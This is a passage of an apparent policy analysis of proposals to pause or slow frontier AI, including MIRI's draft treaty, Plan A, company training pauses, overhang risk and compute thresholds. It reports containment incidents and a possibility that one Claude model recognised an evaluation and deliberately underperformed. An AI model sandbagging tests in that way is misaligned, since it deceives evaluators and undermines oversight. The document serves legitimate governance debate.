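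OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described both the pauses and this decision as ways of pacing development. But the two have different effects, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Withholding it from customers therefore need not slow the self-improvement that worries Amodei. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

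Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had stopped outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Amodei acknowledged incidents at Anthropic similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. In November he disclosed a delay of at least six weeks to the first large training run of Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work, and said it would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

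Yet in February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later, without that pledge in force, it delayed a major training run. Anthropic made both decisions itself and could reverse either.

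The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, leaves companies almost as free. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Amodei welcomes it as support for outside evaluation. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and confirming that a company follows its own rules does not limit how fast the company develops AI.

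OpenAI's two training pauses do support one part of the case for pacing, that developers can use extra time well. 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей* reports that OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own systems and found previously unknown weaknesses, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. But most of this work was on containment, and engineers can repair a network filter in days, so it gives little indication of how long alignment would take. The pauses also totaled only 25 days, a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei wants.

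OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. On 23 October, three weeks after it resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its active defences, but the evaluators had not yet confirmed that every problem was gone.

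A binding halt would have to restrain, possibly for years, developers and governments that wanted to continue and suspected their rivals of cheating. The companies that paused in 2026 chose to do so, set their own terms and expected to resume soon. Their pauses show that a company can stop and restart a large training programme without disaster, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an unwilling party would comply.

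### Whether anyone knows the safe pace

People who want a full halt reply that nobody knows what pace is safe. If developers cannot predict what a training run will produce, as Scher and colleagues argue, they cannot know whether the next model will escape control, and taking eighteen months instead of six to build a dangerous model would not make it safer. Greg Casar, one of the American sponsors of a ban on superintelligence, responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

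thezvi presses Amodei on the same point. He finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how it would notice if it could not. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country and company. If Amodei would, his objection is mainly to stopping alone. If he would not, he must think that the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger even when no rival can take the lead.

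Supporters of pacing can answer that, with conditions in place, no one needs to know the safe pace in advance. Each new step depends on evidence about the last one, and if that evidence is poor, developers delay the next training run until it improves, however long that takes. Ending a halt raises the same problem, because someone must decide whether restarting is safe, perhaps with much less experience of advanced models.

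That is a good answer if tests reveal danger in time and somebody is willing to act on them. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this leaves the judgement to a company with a large commercial interest in continuing. The conditional treaty is better because it gives the judgement to public institutes. Evaluations are immature, however, so an honest institute would often have to report that it did not know whether a model was safe. Under a halt, the developer would then have to wait. A slowdown protects people from the worst outcomes only if it also requires developers to wait in such cases.

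## The case against a moratorium

Some opponents of a moratorium think the danger is imaginary, while others share MIRI's fears but expect a halt to make things worse. Some objections apply to every halt, because if AI poses little danger, even a perfect treaty would needlessly give up decades of progress. Other objections apply only to certain designs. For example, if the concern is that a rival would overtake whoever stopped, negotiators could address it by binding the rival too.

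### Doubts about the danger

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, doubts that today's methods can produce what MIRI fears. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a ban on training larger models would deprive the world of useful products without preventing a catastrophe.

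That argument is stronger against relying on a compute ceiling than against fearing superintelligence, because a different method might still produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect alternatives to deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind today's models, to need far less computing power. They admit that their agreement would fail if such a method succeeded, and they might extend its research restrictions to any method that looked likely to lead to superintelligence.

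President Trump called warnings about the dangers of AI "a hoax" in September 2026 and said "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He was on the phone to Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, who has also dismissed AI risks as overblown.

Trump and his former AI adviser David Sacks question the motives of company heads who want rules. Trump finds it suspicious that executives would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks suspects regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that handicap newer rivals. A moratorium gives Sacks some grounds for suspicion, because the companies with the best existing models could keep selling them while nobody else could train models as good. But even if the executives' motives are bad, their warnings could still be true, and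 MIRI, which sells no models, gives a more drastic warning than the companies do.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has milder doubts. Its paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but calls the resulting acceleration and risks "less understood". IFP therefore proposes thresholds for particular research activities. A company that crossed one would face pressure to move resources elsewhere, for example into new applications of existing AI, but would not have to stop all frontier work.

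Supporters of a halt usually answer such doubts by multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of people alive. This is an effective reply to someone who puts the chance at 1%, but not to a thorough sceptic. At one in ten million, the expected toll is 800 people, and delaying a single medicine could cause more deaths than that. The sceptic therefore has to justify a very low estimate. LeCun's doubts about language models do not justify one, because they do not rule out danger from other methods. Nor does IFP's uncertainty, which allows for high risks as well as low ones, though it also makes MIRI's 10% look like a guess.

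*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AI might replace humanity but still opposes a pause. It predicts that AI that can do human work will raise economic growth at least tenfold, with most growth then coming from AI, and compares pausing it now to pausing electricity in 1880. A reader replied that growth would still exceed 5% a year if capabilities froze at their 2027 level, because firms would keep adapting existing AI to uses such as robotics. The author doubted this and pointed out that limits on chips would also make robots more expensive to train, but neither of them offered a calculation.

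Any halt that works would mean giving up some growth, and a longer halt would mean giving up more. But the author is willing to accept the risk partly because of an unusual moral view, that the future experiences of digital minds matter so much that human extinction would not destroy everything valuable. People who reject that view have to weigh faster growth against their own survival. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote Plan A, told Semafor that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks. That is a fair defense of a temporary halt, but under a permanent one the world would never get the growth.

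### Handing the lead to a rival

The American government's main objection is that a halt would help China. Trump told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He also thought winning would help deal with the risks.

On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he had just returned from a summit at which Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

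The objection is sound against a halt by the United States alone. MIRI agrees, which is why its draft would bind China and eventually everyone else. The objection needs a further premise to work against a halt that binds both countries. The premise could be that China would cheat undetected, which depends on the quality of the inspections. It could also be that the United States would gain more by winning the race than by stopping it together with China, but winning is worth something only if the winner can control what it builds.

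Bessent's own account of the race also weakens the case for hurry. He thought China was probably many years behind in making chips. If so, the United States would have some time to negotiate. However, Chinese developers may be much closer in model quality, and they have been able to rent computing power abroad. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals on 16 November.

A halt could also shift the balance between rivals while everyone complies. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that broadly supports the plan, raises this worry. The United States' share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Companies would also have to publish their algorithms, so China would catch up on methods too. If the agreement then collapsed, China would enter the new race in a much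 stronger position. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory would produce a single global dictator, but it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

The worry applies less to the MIRI draft, which does not require companies to share algorithms. No country could train a model above the ceiling, so the countries with the best models would keep their advantage while the halt lasted. That should appeal to the United States, but it gives China a reason to refuse the agreement.

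### Chips and ideas in waiting

Even a halt that everyone obeys might cause problems when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. If chips and better methods accumulate during a halt, the first training run afterwards could produce a huge jump in capability, leaving people little time to adapt.

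The objection was common in the 2023 debate over the proposed six-month pause. AI researcher Nora Belrose published the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* that year, and Sam Altman gave the danger of an overhang as a reason for OpenAI to move fast.

A small calculation shows how much the moratorium's design matters. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, and algorithmic progress makes each operation about three times as useful. Suppose a halt lasts three years and any trend it doesn't restrict continues at the same rate.

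| What the halt stops | What keeps growing | Possible jump after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | Chips and methods | 4.5³ × 3³ ≈ 2,460 times |
| Large runs and research on methods | Chips | 4.5³ ≈ 91 times |
| Large runs and growth in the number of chips | Methods and the quality of chip designs | 3³ × 1.3³ ≈ 59 times |
| All three | The quality of chip designs | 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times |

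The 1.3 in the last two rows is the factor by which computing power per dollar improves each year, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Both rows assume that engineers keep designing better chips but factories do not add to the stock of chips, so developers could buy 2.2 times as much computing power for the same money once the halt ended.

The larger figures are probably too high. Companies buy chips at the present rate largely to train bigger models, so they would have less reason to buy them during a halt. Researchers also find better methods partly by experimenting at scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various compute caps. It concludes that caps ten to a hundred times below the 2025 frontier might slow algorithmic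 progress. The MIRI ceiling is at least ten times below that frontier, so it might slow research even without direct restrictions.

If construction stopped as well, developers could not make the whole jump at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a major upgrade of a chip factory at about two years. The largest data centres take two to about five years to build.

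Estimates of the jump also depend heavily on how fast chips improve. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* assumed that each of three chip generations would be four times as good as the last, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. The commenter got the fourfold figure by comparing how fast two consumer graphics cards run models. If chips instead improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same money would buy 2.2 times as much after three years, which is the figure in the table.

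Today the overhang argument is mainly about Plan A, which would restrain software from about 2030 while letting the number of chips grow. Forethought calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day if it failed in 2040 (about 600 times faster). A country that feared a rival might secretly start an intelligence explosion would be tempted to start one first.

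Plan A proposes putting American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's. Forethought doubts that a government would do so. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops both sides from striking, but under Plan A a government would have to strike and lose its own data centres in return.

Forethought leans towards freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly, since governments could add chips later more easily than get companies to give them up. But developers might then have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read.

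The 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people who invoke an overhang often don't make clear whether they think a pause would do harm or would only help less than its supporters hope. In the table's top row, developers end up after three years about where they would have been without a halt. The halt has not made them less safe if alignment researchers used the time well. It would do harm only if the speed of the final jump added more danger than the extra years of research removed.

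Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests this in a mathematical model of one AI company. In the model, each month of operating an AI system carries risk, and so does each step to a stronger one. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan then adds a 12-month pause at the start, during which the company's computing power keeps growing, and assumes that safety research achieves nothing, so any change in risk must come from the pause and the extra computing power.

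If H is the total of the monthly risks, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386. The pause adds 0.028 because the company spends an extra year operating its weakest model. It also removes 0.201 because the company later has more computing power, which shortens its time at the dangerous levels. H falls to about 1.213, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, because the company spends the year operating a much more dangerous model.

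In this model, the overhang makes an early pause slightly safer. The result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger. If danger grows faster than speed, as people who worry about overhangs believe, catching up quickly could make the pause harmful. Gan also takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than from measurements, and models a one-year pause rather than a halt of decades.

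The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that racing does not prevent an overhang either, because the large amount of hardware used to train a frontier model can then run many copies of it at high speed. The site also notes that Altman went on to greatly increase the supply of computing hardware he had warned about.

The MIRI draft restricts research, which removes much of the overhang in methods, but it lets factories keep making chips as long as inspectors track them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this could make breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. The stockpile would be much less dangerous if the halt ended as planned and the ceiling rose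 in small steps than if the agreement suddenly collapsed.

### Power and free inquiry

Belrose opposed even a pause that every country joined. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she wrote that people should be "quite worried" about the global government a moratorium would need. In 2026, critics of Plan A called its chip controls an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon".

The blogger Scott Alexander quotes and answers these phrases in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the controls to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and submit to inspections. These rules annoy doctors and patients but have not produced a police state. AI chips should be easier to regulate, because fewer factories make them. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so ordinary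 laptops do not contain one. Training a frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

Alexander concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom by banning new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To compensate, the plan would require companies to publish their research so that many of them could build comparable systems. He worries that a government might adopt the ban without the publication rule. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A would make all computing visible to governments without establishing how those governments would make decisions.

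Alexander's comparison is a good defence of inspecting chip factories, but it does not cover the MIRI draft's restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, whereas regulating Xanax does not require interviewing chemists about their ideas.

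Scher and colleagues reply that racing would concentrate power far more than a halt would, because a handful of people might control an aligned superintelligence. Even if somebody solves alignment, this reply shows only that a halt is better than an unregulated race. A critic might prefer Amodei's slowdown, which would put evaluators inside a few companies without restricting what researchers everywhere may study. The new powers would also exist from the first day of a halt, whereas a private superintelligence might never arrive.

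A halt might also only postpone the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI as one condition for ending their proposed halt, and whoever directed that project would hold enormous power. They say a halt would give the world time to set up proper governance first. It might, but the United States and China would run the agreement in the meantime and would have little reason to share control.

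Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that a democracy can survive such powers, but many critics object to the existing surveillance too.

The comparison with a race does not address the loss of free inquiry. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but expect the alternative to be worse. Their draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. If methods kept improving threefold a year, after three years that limit would have to be 27 times lower, or less than one chip, to prevent the same capabilities. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous too, and governments would have to monitor them or give up the ban.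 Restricting some tens of thousands of researchers could therefore spare billions of computer owners from monitoring, which is a strong argument if the restrictions work. If forbidden methods leaked anyway, governments would want to monitor home computers as well, and people would lose both free inquiry and the freedom to use their computers unwatched.

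## Where the ban would begin: training compute, capability or design

How much a halt would restrict freedom and economic growth depends largely on where the ban begins. The line should separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. It must also be clear enough that an inspector can tell before a training run starts whether it is legal, and that two governments that distrust each other reach the same answer. Proposals define the line by the amount of computation used to train a system, by what the finished system can do, or by its design.

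### The two limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval in advance, and inspectors would monitor the run. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without telling the authorities. Further training of existing models would have a separate, lower limit.

In the monitored band, a developer would have to show inspectors its training code and data, estimate the total computation, and use only methods on an approved list. The Coalition Technical Body could demand copies of the model during and after training, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

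The total would include all computation used to adjust a model's weights, at every stage of training. Developers would count operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they could not lower the total by switching number formats.

The limits fit the size of the largest chip cluster that people could keep without monitoring, 16 H100s. In FP8, an 8-bit number format, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice as many as in the 16-bit format. At the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s manage

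16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. A hobbyist is unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident, and a cheat with one unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach the upper limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach it in little more than a day, so the upper limit would have little effect unless inspectors watch the large data centres.

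By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the frontier to leave a margin in case training methods improve. Their precedent for a limit below what countries already have is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

Another precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit prevents many of the disputes that vaguer wording would cause. But a limit in FLOP is less direct than the treaty's limit on explosive force, because compute is only one of the ingredients of a capable model.

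### Higher numbers in European and American rules

Governments already use compute thresholds, but only to decide which developers have extra duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer has additional obligations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

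California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Both laws define such a risk by the harm it could do: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in losses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 16 H100s |
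|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring begin | 7.3 days |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban begins | 2 years |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 years |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 years |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI | 10 years |
| 10²⁵ | EU: additional obligations | 20 years |
| 10²⁶ | Revoked US order: reporting | 200 years |

The MIRI ceiling is ten times lower than the European threshold, even though the first is a ban and the second only triggers extra obligations. Training DeepSeek-R1 would have been illegal under the MIRI draft, while in Europe the model falls below the threshold. One would expect a ban to start higher than a duty to report, because a ban set too low prevents harmless products from being made, whereas a reporting threshold set too low only creates unnecessary paperwork. MIRI sets its ceiling so low because it believes that one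 mistake in the other direction could kill everyone. People who think the danger is smaller or further off have little reason to accept so wide a margin.

### Capability as the line

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. They propose limiting training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Definitions based on capability already exist for other purposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent audits of companies that develop frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Both thresholds rise as the best models improve,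 which suits auditors because people understand the newest systems least.

A moving definition of frontier AI would work badly in a ban. Suppose the best system scores 100 when a halt begins, and the best one a year earlier scored 80. Any system that scores 80 or more then counts as frontier AI. A year into the halt, the threshold has risen to 100, because that was the best score a year earlier, and a developer could legally train a model that scores 99. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that very few systems would meet their definition if progress slowed.

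Negotiators could solve that problem by fixing the threshold score on the day the treaty begins. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and by then its developer could use it internally or a spy could steal it. Tests during training would give some warning but could miss an ability that appears late. To forecast a model's score before training starts, a regulator would have to rely heavily on the planned amount of computation, so the rule would work much like a compute limit.

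The tests are also too imprecise for a legal threshold. Anthropic has tested how much its models help people plan dangerous biological work, and it treats a doubling of people's scores as a warning level. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below that level, while the later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so chance could explain both the rise and the fall. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

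Companies do not agree on what to measure. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model is expected to cause, so a model could cross one but not the other. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for AI research done by AI that would fit all three companies' policies. A model would meet it by making AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. This might be a good trigger for stricter safeguards, but it would be too late to start a ban, because by the time anyone could confirm that a model had met the threshold, the field would have made at least fifteen months of ordinary progress in three months.

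The MIRI draft defines superintelligence by capability, as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could test for that safely, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to prove how much computation a developer had used, not what the model could do or what its makers intended.

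### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre starts from the kind of system a developer sets out to build. He describes human-level AI as a combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A program that predicts protein shapes can far surpass people at its one task without being general or autonomous. A self-driving car acts autonomously but can only drive. Aguirre would encourage such tools, along with general assistants that work under close human supervision. Under the rule on the Keep the Future Human website, nobody should build a system with high levels of all three properties until people can guarantee that it is secure.

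This approach has two advantages over a compute limit. It gives developers a description of what they may build, and it would cover a superintelligence created by a new method with very little hardware. Scher and colleagues had difficulty covering new methods in their own draft. They admit that their definition of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers, but they fear that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to invent something the ban didn't cover.

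Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to regulate because it can be added after training. Ansari explains that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent when someone gives it tools, a lasting memory and software that keeps it working in a loop. A company could therefore train a capable general model, sell it as a passive assistant and leave customers to add the autonomy. Several leading companies now sell agents themselves, so some existing products may already cross the line Aguirre drew in 2025.

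All three properties are also matters of degree, so a treaty would have to state how many hours of unsupervised work make a system highly autonomous, or how many kinds of task make it general. American and Chinese inspectors could disagree in good faith about the same system.

Aguirre combines his definition with caps on computation, which security features built into the chips would help to enforce. Developers of more limited systems would be legally protected from strict liability, while the most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before development began. It is sensible to combine these measures, because a court examining a system after an accident can judge how autonomous it was, but an inspector often cannot tell from the plan for a training run. Even the leading design-based proposal therefore needs a compute limit to stop dangerous systems in advance.

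### What a compute limit misses

Ansari considers training thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve closer examination, but not enough by themselves, because more and more capability comes from what people do with a model after its main training run.

Small models are one reason for concern. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also simulated several kinds of fraud and disinformation using models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and nearly all of the simulations could run on consumer hardware. He concedes that developers may train models to do well on particular tests, and that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough to carry out the schemes.

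However, a small model does not necessarily take little computation to train. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP,

which is inside MIRI's monitored band. Puri's results are therefore better evidence that capable models are becoming easy to run than that people could train new ones unnoticed. Scher and colleagues say that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have seemed innocuous so far, but that someone would have to keep checking. The most doubtful cases are specialised models, above all biological ones, which can be dangerous in one field while doing poorly on general tests.

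Post-training is a second way to gain capability with little computation. The first rules for frontier AI looked mainly at pre-training, the large initial run. Brundage and colleagues cite this focus as an example of a measure that went wrong, since reinforcement learning and the computation spent on running models have both become more important. The MIRI draft counts post-training too, but this helps only if large gains need a lot of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that a little extra training can greatly improve a model's reasoning.

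A third source of capability is inference, which existing compute thresholds ignore. Longer computation or repeated attempts at a problem can replace some training. Ansari suggests, as an illustration, not a measurement, that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that computes for longer. If these numbers were right, a model at the MIRI ceiling could match one trained with a hundred times as much computation.

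This would take a great deal of computing power for each hard problem. Heavy use would also require large clusters, which inspectors would monitor under the MIRI draft. But the draft does not cap such use, and Scher and colleagues list the growing importance of inference among the developments that could weaken their agreement.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of a model's potential. That would be hard to enforce, because a developer can add up the operations in a training run but cannot know in advance how much computation people will use in total to run the model. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring or restricting how people run models. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use, but none would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

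The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Negotiators would then have to decide whether these attempts count towards the compute limit. If the attempts don't count, a developer could do most of the work of improving a model outside the limit.

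### Why a lower limit would catch ordinary work

The obvious response to all these gaps is to lower the limit. To see what that would affect, Puri estimated the computation in five ordinary uses of AI:

| Ordinary use | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's e-mail for fraud at a 1,000-person organisation | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
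| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |

Puri concludes that each of these needs more computation than any of the harmful schemes he simulated, but his inputs do not support this for the first row. His smallest disinformation campaign has 50,000 posts of 50 tokens, written by a model with 2 billion weights. At about two operations per weight and token, that takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, at least a hundred times more than the call centre needs. His e-mail figure also seems too low. He counts 800,000 tokens, but his assumptions of 1,000 people, 100 e-mails each and 100 tokens per e-mail give 10 million.

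But his main argument still holds despite these corrections. A limit low enough to stop the small disinformation campaign would also stop the protein research, which needs ten to a hundred times as much computation. A regulator cannot tell from the amount of computation whether someone is studying proteins or deceiving voters. Puri therefore looks to other protections against small models, such as tests for dangerous abilities, better defences and public education, though he finds weaknesses in each.

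Only the last row of the table describes a training run. The other four uses are inference, as are the harmful schemes, so no limit on training would affect them once the models exist. Even the recommendation system needs at most a thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. The draft would not restrict any of the five uses, and lowering the monitoring threshold somewhat would not change that.

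The authorities could not lower the training-compute threshold far without having to supervise students and small firms as well as AI companies. The owner of a single H100 would cross a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in about twelve days of training, and one of 10¹⁹ FLOP in less than three hours. A training limit can therefore restrain the few organisations able to build the largest models, but it offers very little protection against the misuse of small ones.

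## What could continue: existing models and exempted uses

The MIRI draft would place strict limits on new models but let people go on using ChatGPT and other existing systems. Large data centres could stay where they are, under inspection. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The Executive Council could limit chip production, but Scher and colleagues want any limit to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses.

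These freedoms would have conditions. If inspectors could not determine what a monitored cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, although people in those countries could still rent them remotely.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Running an existing model on up to 16 H100s | Free and unmonitored |
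| Running an existing model on a larger cluster | Allowed in a declared building, under inspection |
| Any training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval; listed techniques only |
| Training an older model further, with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval; listed techniques only |
| Training an older model further, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without an exemption |

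A university or small company could build many specialised tools within the free band's limit of 10²² FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so this is enough to train a model with a billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

### The list of approved techniques

For training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only the methods on a list kept by the Coalition Technical Body. The list would cover a model's architecture, the algorithm that adjusts its weights, the selection of training data and the way developers divide the work among chips. Inspectors would compare the training code with the list before approving a run. During training, the developer could make only small changes from a set agreed beforehand, and would have to report them.

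Suppose a weather service plans a training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, and its engineers have a new algorithm that would halve the cost. Inspectors could not approve the run until the technical body had listed the algorithm, and either the United States or China could veto the listing. They would have good reason to, because the same algorithm might halve the cost of training a dangerous general model. The inspectors would also ask where the algorithm came from, since Scher and colleagues treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence of forbidden research. The listing requirement would therefore hold back some narrow AI too, even though the draft encourages research on particular applications.

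### Who could grant an exemption

The technical body could exempt particular activities from the training limits. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, as well as other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exemption could let a developer train above the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling under the body's oversight. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it could instead create a presumption of approval. The United States and China would not have to agree beforehand, but either could veto an exemption.

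The clause sets no upper limit on the size of an exempted training run and does not require the resulting model to be narrow. A car company might argue that a safe vehicle must respond to road signs, gestures and spoken instructions, and ask to train a large model on images and language. The Director-General could agree in good faith and so permit the kind of general system the ban is meant to prevent.

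The veto is the main protection against such a mistake, but a government could also use it to hold back the other country's car industry. The two governments might instead trade approvals, each accepting the other's doubtful cases. It is also unclear how much a presumption of approval would help a developer, because the American and Chinese inspectors at the site must normally both approve a run, and the draft does not say whether the presumption binds them.

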